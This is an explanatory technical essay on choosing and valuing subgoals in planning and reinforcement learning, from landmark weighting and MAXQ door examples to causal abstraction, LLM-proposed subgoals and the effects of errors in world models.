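The landmarks in this problem are sets of locations, such as "at location 7, 10 or 13". The car has to pass through at least one location in each set, but the landmark doesn't distinguish between safe and unsafe ones. The fastest way to achieve the first landmark is to drive to location 3. The car can still reach the goal from there, but success is no longer guaranteed. If a route had three stops without spares, the car would get past all of them with probability 0.5³ = 0.125.

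More rollouts don't correct this. They make LAMP's estimate of how easily it can reach the landmark more accurate, but that estimate doesn't penalize reaching it at location 3. With 5,000 rollouts, even a weight of 0.2 reduced the success rate from 1.00 to 0.47. One likely reason is that LAMP also uses the weighted values to choose actions during its rollouts, so its estimates for the goal come partly from simulated trips in which the car has left the safe route to reach a landmark.

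Chan suggests adding a way to detect and avoid dead ends, and adjusting the weight during planning. The best weight varied with both the problem and the number of rollouts, so a user can't just reuse the one that worked best in the blocks problem.

### Leaving a room by the nearest door

The same mistake can make a plan less efficient even when there are no dead ends. Thomas Dietterich illustrates this in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* with a robot that must leave a room to reach a goal in the next one. The room has an upper door and a lower door, and the goal is closer to the upper one.

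Dietterich distinguishes two standards for a policy built from subtasks:

- A policy is **recursively optimal** if the agent carries out each subtask in the best way for that subtask alone, given how it carries out any smaller subtasks within it.
- A policy is **hierarchically optimal**, as in the previous section, if it is the best the hierarchy allows for the whole task.

In Dietterich's example, a recursively optimal robot whose subtask is simply "leave the room" uses the nearest door. The hierarchically optimal policy is always to use the upper door, even from places closer to the lower one.

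In a constructed case where every move counts equally, the robot starts 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower one. The rest of the trip takes 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one.

| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The robot leaves the room sooner if it takes the lower door, but it reaches the goal later. The choice between the two courses in the previous section has the same structure.

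### Valuing the state in which a subgoal ends

The planner can correct this by including the value of the state in which the subtask ends. The agent should then choose the policy for the subtask that maximises

E[R + V(s_end)]

where R is the total reward during the subtask and V(s_end) is the value of continuing from its final state. For the robot, the upper door scores −4 − 2 = −6 and the lower door −2 − 6 = −8, so it uses the upper door. It should use the lower door only if that door is more than 4 moves closer.

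This also works when actions have uncertain outcomes. If the agent cares only about reaching the goal, V(s_end) is the agent's chance of reaching it from the final state. In triangle tireworld, reaching the first landmark at location 3 would be worth less than reaching it at a location from which the car is certain to reach the goal.

These values are hard to find because they depend on everything the agent does later. Guestrin and Gordon, in *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs*, point out that once the values of the doorways are fixed, a planner can solve each room separately. But to get the right values, it needs to know how the robot will behave in the next room.

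Their own method lets separate planners revise their plans together. Each planner handles a small part of the problem and sends its neighbours messages rewarding actions that help it and penalising those that hurt it. For example, a car's speed controller may need more engine power. If the engine controller can supply this only with a large penalty, the speed controller makes a new plan that needs less. The planners continue until their plans stop changing. The result may not be optimal, but it matches the plan that a single planner would produce for the whole problem using a particular approximation method.

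*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, by Marthi, Russell and Andre, reduces how much information the planner has to keep. The routine for the larger task gives the subtask's routine a value for each state the subtask could end in. These values need to depend only on variables that the subtask can affect and that matter to the larger task. If the robot's battery level matters later and depends on its route to the door, the values should include it. They can leave out the weather, which the robot can't affect, and the exact time it spent in each corner of the room, which doesn't matter later.

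Taking later events into account can make routines harder to reuse. A robot that always uses the nearest door can use the same routine in any task that requires leaving the room. If its choice of door depends on where it is going next, it may need a different routine for each destination.

### Reward-respecting subtasks

A subtask can also ignore the reward an agent loses on the way to a subgoal. The shortest path to a hallway may cross an area where the agent loses reward, and the agent would still take that path if its subtask counted only steps. In the subtasks that Richard Sutton and co-authors propose in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent continues to receive the rewards of the main problem and gets a bonus if it stops in a state with the desired feature.

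The bonus for feature i in state s is

(w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) × xᵢ(s)

Here xᵢ(s) measures how strongly the feature is present in state s, and wᵢ is the feature's existing weight in the agent's estimate of a state's value. Adding the bonus to that estimate replaces wᵢ with the chosen weight w̄ᵢ. The agent therefore has an extra reason to reach the feature, but it still considers what else makes one final state better than another.

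The size of the bonus matters. Sutton and co-authors tried weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 in a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway, where the desired feature was being in the hallway. With a weight of 1, planning was much faster than with a subtask of taking the shortest path to the hallway, and a weight of 10 preserved the advantage. With a weight of 100, the agent behaved much as if it were taking the shortest path.

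Suppose, for example, that rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay. A short route reaches the hallway in 4 steps but passes through an area where the agent incurs a penalty of 3 in present value. A long route takes 8 steps and has no penalty. The bonus is worth 0.656 of its full value by the short route (0.9⁴) and 0.430 by the long one (0.9⁸).

| Bonus | Value of the short route | Value of the long route | Agent's choice |
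|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.34 | 0.43 | Long |
| 10 | 3.56 | 4.30 | Long |
| 100 | 62.61 | 43.05 | Short |

The agent switches to the short route when the bonus is above about 13, because getting the bonus four steps earlier is then worth more than the 3 it loses on the way. Keeping the original rewards in a subtask therefore protects them only if the bonus is small enough that they still affect the choice.

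## Choosing which subgoals to plan with

A planner can often describe the same part of a plan in several ways. The person in debt could aim for a better-paid job, a higher income, or an extra 5,000 in the bank. The last is a poor subgoal because the person could achieve it by borrowing, which brings them no closer to being out of debt. Other subgoals do no harm but aren't worth having, because finding them takes longer than planning without them.

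A candidate subgoal should therefore have a definite effect and offer a net saving. Its effect is definite if achieving it changes the chance of reaching the goal by the same amount however the agent achieves it. It offers a net saving if it saves more planning work than it takes to find.

### Why total cholesterol is a poor subgoal

Spirtes and Scheines (2004) use total cholesterol and heart disease as an example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol is a sum of components. In their example, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) raises the risk of heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) lowers it, so the effect of total cholesterol depends on which component changes.

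In a constructed version, each component is either low (0) or high (1), and the total is their sum.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0 | 0.10 |
| High | Low | 1 | 0.20 |
| Low | High | 1 | 0.05 |
| High | High | 2 | 0.15 |

Suppose a patient has high LDL and high HDL, which puts their risk at 0.15, and a planner adopts the subgoal of reducing the total to 1. Lowering either component with a drug achieves this, but lowering LDL reduces the risk to 0.05, while lowering HDL raises it to 0.20. P(heart disease | do(total = 1)) therefore has no single value, because the risk depends on how the total gets to 1.

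Data on the total can hide this. If 70% of people with a total of 1 have low LDL and high HDL, their average risk is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.095. A planner using this figure would expect either drug to help. A randomised trial of the LDL drug would show that the drug helps, but the planner would be wrong to conclude that lowering the total by other means helps too.

The product rule for a single causal path also fails here, because the total doesn't screen off the choice of drug from heart disease. Among patients who have reduced their total to 1, their risk of heart disease still depends on which drug they took.

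### The consistency condition

Research on causal abstraction states the requirement more generally. It compares a detailed causal model with a summary model that has fewer or coarser variables. Here, the detailed model contains LDL, HDL and heart disease, and the summary model contains only the total and heart disease. A function τ converts each detailed state into a summary state, and a function ω converts each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the summary model. The summary is consistent if, for every allowed intervention i and every summary state y,

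P_detailed(τ(x) = y | do(i)) = P_summary(y | do(ω(i)))

In words, intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) proposed this condition, and *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) developed it further.

For the patient with high LDL and high HDL, the condition fails:

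| Detailed intervention | Result, after summarising | Corresponding summary intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Set LDL to low | Total 1, risk 0.05 | do(total = 1) |
| Set HDL to low | Total 1, risk 0.20 | do(total = 1) |

The summary model can give only one risk for do(total = 1), so it must be wrong about at least one of the drugs.

Whether a subgoal has a definite effect depends on which ways of achieving it are allowed. If the LDL drug were the only treatment available, the summary model could give a risk of 0.05 for do(total = 1) and always be right about this patient. The same subgoal can have a definite effect for one agent but not for another, and it can lose its definite effect when an agent gains a new way to achieve it.

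The planner could also choose a more specific subgoal. Lowering LDL reduces the risk by 0.10 whether HDL is high or low, so "LDL is low" has a definite effect in this model. Or it could keep the total as a subgoal but record that the risk would be between 0.05 and 0.20, much as a sound abstract action has a range of possible results.

Most planners do not need exact consistency. If the two drugs led to risks of 0.05 and 0.06, a planner that ignored the difference would be wrong by at most 0.01. That error would matter only when the planner had to choose between plans whose risks were about that close.

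### When a subgoal is worth finding

Let F be the work of finding a set of subgoals, C₀ the work of planning without them, and C₁ the work of planning with them. If the planner can use the same subgoals on n similar problems, they offer a net saving when

F < n × (C₀ − C₁)

In the best case from Chan's calculation, four subgoals reduced the search by 531,333 sequences. If finding the subgoals took as much work as examining 2 million sequences, the total work avoided would exceed that from the fourth such problem onward.

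Correa and co-authors (2023) proposed that people choose subgoals in roughly this way. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, describe the proposal as three nested choices: which actions to take to reach a subgoal, which sequence of subgoals to follow, and which subgoals to have available. The proposal assumes the planner chooses a complete sequence of subgoals before acting. Binder, Mattar and colleagues consider this assumption adequate for navigation tasks where people can retrace their steps, but not for building things, where early choices limit what is possible later.

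Their own experiments used virtual block towers. Participants had to exactly fill the outline of a tower with blocks of four shapes, and couldn't move a block once they had placed it. Each subgoal was to fill a rectangular part of the outline. Any arrangement that fills the rectangle leaves the same outline to build on, so these subgoals come close to having a definite effect, although some arrangements may be less stable than others.

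Binder and colleagues estimated how hard each subgoal was to plan by counting the states a search program examined before finding a solution. They also timed 80 people planning the same subgoals. In 66% of pairs of subgoals that covered the same area, the one that was harder for the program also took people longer.

They then simulated several ways of choosing subgoals on 500 towers. The value of a subgoal g was

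U(g) = P(g) − λ × C(g)

where P(g) is the proportion of the tower it completes, C(g) is the planning cost, and λ determines how much that cost matters. A myopic planner chose the subgoal with the highest value. A lookahead planner chose the first subgoal of the best pair. The results for λ = 0.1 were:

| Planner | Candidate subgoals examined | States searched to plan the moves | Problems that ended in a dead end |
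|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 111 | 13.6 | 68% |
| Lookahead | 1,141 | 9.0 | 17% |

A third planner, which examined every complete sequence of up to three subgoals, reduced the search to 8.6 states. The state counts cover only the towers that all three planners could solve.

Looking ahead reduced the search by fewer than five states but required the planner to examine about 1,000 more candidates. It wouldn't be worthwhile if only planning work counted. Its main benefit is that the planner gets stuck much less often, so a fair calculation of its net benefit has to account for failures.

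Whether subgoals save work also depends on the size of the problem. Without subgoals, the program searched about 81 states for the smallest third of the towers and about 110,000 for the largest third. On a small tower, just examining the candidates could take more work than planning all the moves directly. This comparison is rough because the candidate counts are averages over towers of all sizes.

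People seem able to judge how hard a subgoal is to plan without doing a full search. In the next experiment, participants chose between two subgoals of equal size and picked the easier one 73% of the time. They took 6.7 seconds to choose, while people in the earlier experiment had needed about 10.3 seconds to plan one such subgoal. However, the instructions asked for the subgoal that seemed easier to complete quickly, so the result doesn't show that people would use this judgment unprompted.

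The last experiment addressed this with two groups of 100 people, who had to build the whole tower. The two subgoals in each pair were about equal in size and immediate difficulty, but one made the rest of the tower harder to plan. In both groups, models that included this later difficulty predicted people's choices better than the myopic model did, but they still left much of the predictable variation unexplained. About a quarter of the participants said they rarely or never considered later difficulty, and the models that included it had no reliable advantage in predicting their choices.

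### Goal hierarchies written by hand

A planner doesn't have to find subgoals if a person supplies them. *Probabilistic Hierarchical Goal Network Planning with UCT* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2026) extends one such approach, hierarchical goal network planning, to actions with uncertain outcomes. A goal network is a collection of goals, some of which must be achieved before others. For each type of problem, a person writes methods, which are rules for breaking a goal into subgoals. For example, a method for getting block A onto block B might require both blocks to be clear, and then the gripper to be holding A.

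The planner first removes any goal that is already true and has no earlier goals left to achieve. When there are none, it either applies a method or takes an action. If an attempt to pick up A fails, "holding A" stays in the network and the planner can try again. The planner can also take actions that no method calls for, so it can recover from surprises and work with an incomplete set of methods.

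Unlike landmarks, the subgoals in a method don't have to be necessary for success, so an expert can use them to steer the planner toward one good solution among several. The planner then depends on the expert's judgement, because a good plan might avoid a badly chosen subgoal.

Chan's dissertation describes two planners that use these networks, both based on UCT. The baseline planner treats each combination of a world state and a goal network as a separate case. Given unlimited rollouts, it converges to the best policy, but the number of cases can become enormous. The compressed planner has one entry for each world state and keeps separate estimates for each subgoal. It chooses the action or method u that maximises

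Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, u)

where the sum covers the subgoals that are open now, meaning those with no earlier subgoals left to achieve. This lets it reuse what it learns about a state when the rest of the goal network is different.

Chan compared the two planners on 60 problems of four types, with 1,000 rollouts before each decision and 20 runs per problem. The baseline planner found better solutions to some of the smaller problems, including the first five transport problems. On larger problems it often ran out of memory, while the compressed planner solved many of them and generally found better solutions. Since both planners used the same methods, the comparison shows which planner makes better use of a hand-written hierarchy. It doesn't show how much the hierarchy itself saves, which would also depend on how long Chan spent writing the methods.

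The definition of a method doesn't require its subgoals to have definite effects, so whether they do also depends on who writes the method. Definite effects matter less here than for a planner that uses only a summary, because both planners keep track of the full world state. If two ways of achieving a subgoal lead to different states, the search can give those states different values. But the compressed planner ignores subgoals that aren't open yet, so it may still achieve a subgoal in a way that makes a later one harder, like the robot that leaves by the nearest door.

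### Testing subgoals by intervention

An agent can also discover for itself which subgoals matter. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a craftsman in a simple game who needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe. He knows that these items exist, but not which of them he needs for the others, and he gets a reward only for the pickaxe.

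The agent builds a graph of the subgoals in stages:

1. It learns to collect the items that require nothing else, in this case wood and stone.
2. It chooses one of these, collects it deliberately, and then acts at random for a while.
3. It uses the results to infer which new items it can now obtain.
4. It learns to obtain those items, then chooses another one to test.

Khorasani and colleagues treat step 2 as an intervention. To decide what to test, the agent can estimate the expected causal effect of a set of subgoals A on the final goal while another set B remains unachieved:

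E[goal | do(A = 1), do(B = 0)] − E[goal | do(A = 0), do(B = 0)]

Suppose random play produces a pickaxe 30% of the time when the craftsman has both wood and stone, and never otherwise. The effect of either item is then zero when the other is held at 0, while the effect of having both is 0.3. An agent that tested each item with the other missing would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The framework therefore distinguishes subgoals that require all of their parents in the graph from subgoals that require only one.

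This approach assumes, without testing, that a subgoal has a definite effect, because it treats achieving the subgoal as equivalent to setting a variable. Khorasani and colleagues justify this by assuming that a subgoal stays achieved, which is reasonable for a skill but not for wood that the craftsman might use for something else. Fetching stone also moves the craftsman, whereas do(stone = 1) would leave his position unchanged. His position may affect what he can make in the next few steps, so two ways of getting stone could have different effects.

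Khorasani and colleagues provide better evidence of a net saving. Their framework counts exploration as part of training, and they prove bounds on the total training needed for trees and for one kind of random graph, compared with an agent that chooses subgoals at random. They also report that their method needs less training than existing methods on synthetic problems and in the game Minecraft.

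### Learning an abstract model

An agent can learn a whole summary model and plan in it, instead of finding subgoals one at a time. *EXOPREDICATOR* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated robots. The system learns yes-or-no features, such as "the jug is full", and rules for how the features change. Some rules describe the robot's own actions, while others describe processes that continue without it. For example, if the tap is on and a jug is under it, the jug will be full after a delay. The planner can jump from one change to the next without simulating the moments in between, and it can choose to wait.

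The system trained on one or two tasks in each of five environments, with one demonstration per task. It then attempted 50 new tasks with more objects and more complex goals. The table shows the percentage it solved, averaged over five repetitions.

| Environment | Learned model | Model written by hand | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making coffee | 99.3 | 99.3 | 0 |
| Watering plants | 93.3 | 92.0 | 0 |
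| Boiling water | 92.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Toppling dominoes | 98.7 | 97.3 | 62.0 |
| Moving a ball with fans | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0 |

The 62% for dominoes is misleading because some of those tasks were impossible and the robot got credit for recognising them. Without learning, it judged most domino tasks unsolvable.

The learned model appears to save time overall. Each round of learning took 30 to 360 seconds on 32 processor cores, and the system needed at most three rounds, so it spent no more than about 18 minutes learning each environment. It could then reuse the model for every new task. Planning with the learned model took about two-thirds as long as with the hand-written one for the dominoes, but 3.6 times as long for the fans.

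Liang and colleagues describe the learned model as causally consistent in the sense of Rubenstein et al. The success rates support this only indirectly, since a model can be inconsistent in ways that the test tasks don't reveal. For example, in the rule for heating water, the water in a full jug on a lit burner becomes hot after about 18 time steps. This rule works if the robot always fills the jug from the same tap, but if it could also use a hot kettle, "the jug is full" would no longer have a definite effect on when the water is hot.

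The system did miss one such dependence. It learned that water spills when the tap is on with no jug under it, but not that water also spills when the jug is already full. Whether it is safe to leave the tap on therefore depends partly on how full the jug is, which the learned rule omits. Liang and colleagues give this as part of the reason the system failed some of the boiling tasks.

### Subgoals proposed by language models

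A language model can easily suggest subgoals for almost any goal. These may sound sensible but not lead to a working plan, so the important evidence comes from evaluations that carry the plans out.

Liang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can process both images and text, to plan a sequence of the robot's skills directly. Without examples, it did poorly in all five environments. With demonstrations, it did well at making coffee, where a good plan mostly repeats steps from the demonstration. It did much worse when the robot had to discover a rule by trial and error, such as that each plant grows only if the jug matches the colour of its pot. Newer language models may do better without help.

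Their own system also uses a language model, but only to propose features and possible conditions for each rule. It then scores the proposed rules by how well they explain what the robot has observed, with a preference for simpler rules. Without the language model's proposals, a single rule could have as many as 2⁵⁰ possible sets of conditions. The system also needed the scoring, because otherwise it had to rely on the language model's output, which was unreliable for unusual environments.

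This division of labour also affects the net saving, because asking a language model for every plan costs money each time, while using one to build a reusable model costs money mainly during learning. Liang and colleagues estimate that the language model costs about two cents for a typical round.

In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose subgoals, which their agent, AgentOWL, then tests in practice. AgentOWL learns skills for reaching goals in three Atari games, where each goal is to touch a particular object, such as a key or a platform. Later skills can use earlier ones.

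If none of AgentOWL's existing skills is reliable enough for a goal after training, it uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick a subgoal that the agent can already reach and that might help. It then adds a new skill for getting from the subgoal to the goal. AgentOWL also learns an abstract model of what each skill achieves, which it uses to decide what to try. As training continues, it relies less on this model and more on its own experience in the game. A bad subgoal can waste training time, but the agent doesn't count a goal as mastered until it has reached it in at least about half of the last 100 attempts.

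AgentOWL eventually mastered more goals than the other learning methods in the comparison. Some of those methods learned the easy goals faster but never reached the harder ones. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed the language model's proposals, AgentOWL needed more experience to master the same number of goals, and in the game Pitfall it mastered fewer overall.

In another test, they reset all the skills but kept the abstract model, then trained the agent only to reach a key. Its skills for subgoals on the way to the key improved considerably, while its skills for other subgoals remained poor. The agent had therefore concentrated on the subgoals that helped it reach the key, without any separate reward for reaching them.

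One of their results also bears on definite effects. They moved the agent to a new starting point in the game Private Eye and gave it a skill for getting from there to the old starting point. The agent had already mastered three goals, and without further training it still reached each of them in 100 out of 100 attempts. Without the new skill, its success rate was at most 26%. The old skills evidently worked just as well when the agent travelled to the old starting point as when it started there. This is good evidence that being at the old starting point has a definite effect on those three goals, but not much evidence about other subgoals.

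AgentOWL's abstract model predicts which of the listed goals will be true when a skill ends, then fills in the other details from similar states in its past experience, so it doesn't guarantee definite effects in general. Suppose the agent can reach a ladder by a route that leaves an enemy behind it or by one that doesn't. If the listed goals don't cover the enemy, the model may fill in the wrong details and mispredict what the next skill will do. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that the method is exact only to the extent that knowing which listed goals are true is enough to predict what each skill will do.

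AgentOWL needs less experience in the game, but training it still takes more computation as the number of goals grows. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say this tradeoff is worthwhile only when computation is easier to obtain than data. They also chose the goals by hand and ordered them from easy to hard, so that earlier goals could serve as steps toward later ones. Without that order, the agent can fail at a difficult goal because it hasn't yet learned to reach the subgoals it needs.

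## Planning with a wrong causal model

The guarantees of planners such as BURIDAN and DRIPS hold only if the model's probabilities are correct. If the model is wrong, these planners can accept a plan that will probably fail. The harm depends on the kind of error. If an agent already achieves many different goals, its model can be wrong only to a limited degree.

### How accurate a competent agent's model must be

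Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. By a model they mean an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action leads from one given state to another. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, its actions have the same probabilities at all times, and it can observe the whole state.
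- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

They make no assumptions about how the agent works inside. It might, for example, have learned by trial and error without building an explicit model. Its choices still determine an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

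|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Richens and colleagues extract the estimate by giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. As a constructed example, suppose a robot picks up a block successfully with probability 0.7. Someone who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to make ten attempts and either succeed at most r times or succeed more than r times. The robot has to show with its first action which goal it is aiming for. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so it should pick the more likely goal. The probability of more than six successes is 0.65, and the probability of more than seven is 0.38. A perfect robot therefore aims for "more than r" when r is 6 or lower, and for "at most r" when r is 7 or higher. Since it switches at r = 7 out of ten attempts, its success probability must be about 0.7. More attempts would give a finer estimate.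 An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

The bound shows how depth and reliability affect the result:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.068 |
| 0.7 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.092 |
| 0.7 | 1,001 | 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

Even an unreliable agent needs accurate information if it can handle very deep goals. But in the last row the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could plan as if an event that happens 1% of the time were impossible, even if that event is a dead end.

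The theorem gives no useful bound for agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues prove that none can be derived, even if the agent is perfect. To reach a state in one step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

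Two later papers relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals, and allows agents to choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices, but only if δ is below one half, because an agent that flipped a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

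Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that can't observe the whole state, but points out that the result is odd because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve them by wandering at random without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent wouldn't always need to know how the hidden states change. Nayebi shows that if the test goals depend on distinguishing two histories that lead to clearly different predictions, an agent that can't observe the whole state has to remember which one it has been through to do well.

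Richens and colleagues prove only that the information in the agent's model is present in its choices, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorems also apply only to agents that are good at the goals in question. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that none of its goals test.

Some causal errors don't affect performance on these goals. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a buzzer together 90% of the time, and otherwise does nothing. Current through the lamp might set off the buzzer, or the buzzer's circuit might switch on the lamp. An agent that can only press the button needs the same plans either way. The difference matters once somebody removes the bulb, because the buzzer may then stop working.

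Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show what an agent must know to cope with such changes. They study single decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, but the agent cannot retrain. If the agent would still choose well after every intervention in a large class, its choices determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its utility. The only exceptions are very finely balanced environments. An agent that chooses slightly less well may have missed some weak causal relations.

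In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that may have cured some diseases and caused side effects. To assess these patients without experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms.

Conversely, Richens and Everitt also prove that if each probability in the agent's causal model is off by at most a small amount ε, the agent can find policies that lose expected utility only in proportion to ε. Small errors therefore do limited harm in a single decision, but they can do much more in a long plan.

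### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which have to work. Each succeeds with probability 0.95, but the model puts the figure at 0.99. The plan's chance of success is then

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 according to the model, and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 in reality

An error of 4 percentage points per step becomes an error of 46 points for the whole plan. If a safer plan would succeed 60% of the time, the planner rejects it for one that is much less likely to succeed.

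The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far such errors can grow. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within ε of the true one. Then for any policy and any event G over T steps,

|P_model(G) − P_true(G)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ T × ε

The bound holds because we can pair runs of the policy in the model with runs in the real world so that, if two paired runs have agreed so far, they also agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They then agree for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. Only pairs that disagree can make the two probabilities of G differ, so the difference is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.04 and T = 20, this limit is 0.56, and the actual error is 0.46.

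If only success matters, the planner may overestimate one plan by T × ε and underestimate another by the same amount, so the plan it chooses can be worse than the best one by up to 2 × T × ε. A search that compares many plans is especially likely to pick an overestimated one. Under the simpler limit, the planner needs an ε of 0.0025 to be sure of estimating a 20-step plan to within 0.05. Richens and colleagues also point out that planning for longer sequences of subgoals requires a more accurate model, because errors compound.

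More data corrects this kind of error, since the model has the right structure and only its numbers are wrong. After 100 attempts at a step, the estimated success rate is typically off by about 0.02. Estimates of 0.93 and 0.97 would put the plan's chance of success at 0.23 and 0.54. After 10,000 attempts, the typical error is about 0.002, and the range narrows to 0.34–0.37. But the agent may have rarely tried some steps, and data from other conditions may not apply.

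Another remedy is to replan after each step. If the agent can repeat a failed step, the error hardly matters, because the plan takes 21.1 attempts on average instead of the expected 20.2. If a single failure leads to a dead end, though, replanning doesn't help, and the chance of success is still 0.36.

Replanning also corrects only the agent's beliefs about its current state, not its causal model. After ten successful steps, the planner puts the chance of completing the other ten at 0.90, when the true chance is 0.60. Learning along the way doesn't solve this either, because ten successes in a row are more likely if each step's success rate is 0.99 than if it is 0.95. The first failure suggests a lower rate, but by then the plan has already failed.

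The agent can also plan against a set of models instead of relying on one. A cautious version of this method chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

max over π of min over M of EU_M(π)

where M ranges over the models in the set and EU_M is the expected utility according to M. If the success rate per step could be anywhere from 0.94 to 0.99, the 20-step plan might succeed only 29% of the time, so the planner takes the safer plan. This works when the set includes the true model, but it has a cost. If the true rate were 0.99, the planner would have given up an 82% chance of success for a 60% one. Longer plans suffer more from this caution, because the lowest estimate falls with every added step.

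### Attempts that fail together

C-BURIDAN treats repeated coats of paint as independent, so it calculates the chance that two coats both fail as 0.05² = 0.0025 and the chance that at least one works as 0.9975.

Draper and colleagues mention that humidity might make painting fail more often. If the model leaves humidity out, its effect is already included in the 5% failure rate, so leaving it out makes no difference for a single coat. But suppose 5% of days are humid, and paint never sticks on those days and always sticks on dry ones. If the robot applies both coats on the same day, the second works only when the first has worked, so the chance of a painted widget remains 0.95.

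Most cases lie between these extremes. If f is the probability that a coat fails on a particular day, the chance that two coats both fail is

E[f²] = (E[f])² + Var(f)

The first term is the answer under independence. The second measures how much the failure rate varies from day to day. For example, suppose one day in ten is humid, and a coat fails 41% of the time on humid days and 1% of the time on dry ones. The average failure rate is still 5%, but two coats both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0169, nearly seven times the figure under independence.

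When failures share a cause, assuming they are independent can make backups look too reliable and long sequences of steps look too fragile. If humidity explained every failure in the 20-step plan, all the steps would work on 95% of days, so the plan would succeed 95% of the time instead of the 36% calculated by assuming independence.

Records of repeated attempts on the same day can reveal the error, but records of single coats can't, however many there are, because the success rate is 95% with or without a shared cause. Suppose the robot gives 100 widgets two coats each, and about five of the first coats fail. If failures are independent, nearly all of the second coats on those five widgets should work, and the chance that all five fail is about 3 in 10 million. If humidity explains every failure, all five will fail. Somebody has to look for this pattern, though, because a program that used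 the records only to update its success rate would get 95% again and keep assuming independence.

Replanning has the same weakness. A robot that sees the first coat fail will try again, expecting a 95% chance of success, and will expect the same for the third coat if the second fails. Because it attributes each failure to chance, it has no reason to wait for drier weather.

A robot that considers two models can learn from the failures. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to a model with independent failures and one in which humidity explains them all. Both models give the first failure a probability of 0.05, so it doesn't change the weights. But the second failure has a probability of 0.05 in the first model and 1 in the second. The weight on humidity rises to

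1 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

and the robot should stop painting until the weather changes. This depends on being able to see whether the paint has stuck. In Draper and colleagues' example, the robot has no sensor for that.

The set also has to contain the right kind of model. Suppose a planner allows for a success rate anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97 but still assumes that the coats are independent. It would put the chance of success with two coats between 0.9951 and 0.9991, well above the true figure of 0.95. Allowing every possible dependence between the coats makes the range too wide, from 0.95 to 1, and a planner that considered only the worst case would find no benefit in a second coat.

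### An arrow in the wrong direction

In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016), Ran Spiegler describes decision makers who fit a wrong causal graph to accurate data. One example is the "dieter's dilemma", which he also works through in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017). Half of all people are healthy, whether or not they take a dietary supplement. The level of a chemical in the blood is abnormal only in people who are unhealthy and don't take the supplement. Being healthy is worth 1 and taking the supplement costs k, so nobody should take it.

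The true graph is

supplement → chemical level ← health

but the dieter believes in

supplement → chemical level → health

and estimates each link separately. The supplement does normalise the chemical level, and people with normal levels are healthier on average, so the dieter concludes that it improves health.

Suppose that 50 people out of 200 take the supplement:

| | Healthy, normal level | Unhealthy, normal level | Unhealthy, abnormal level |
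|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the supplement | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Doesn't take it | 75 | 0 | 75 |

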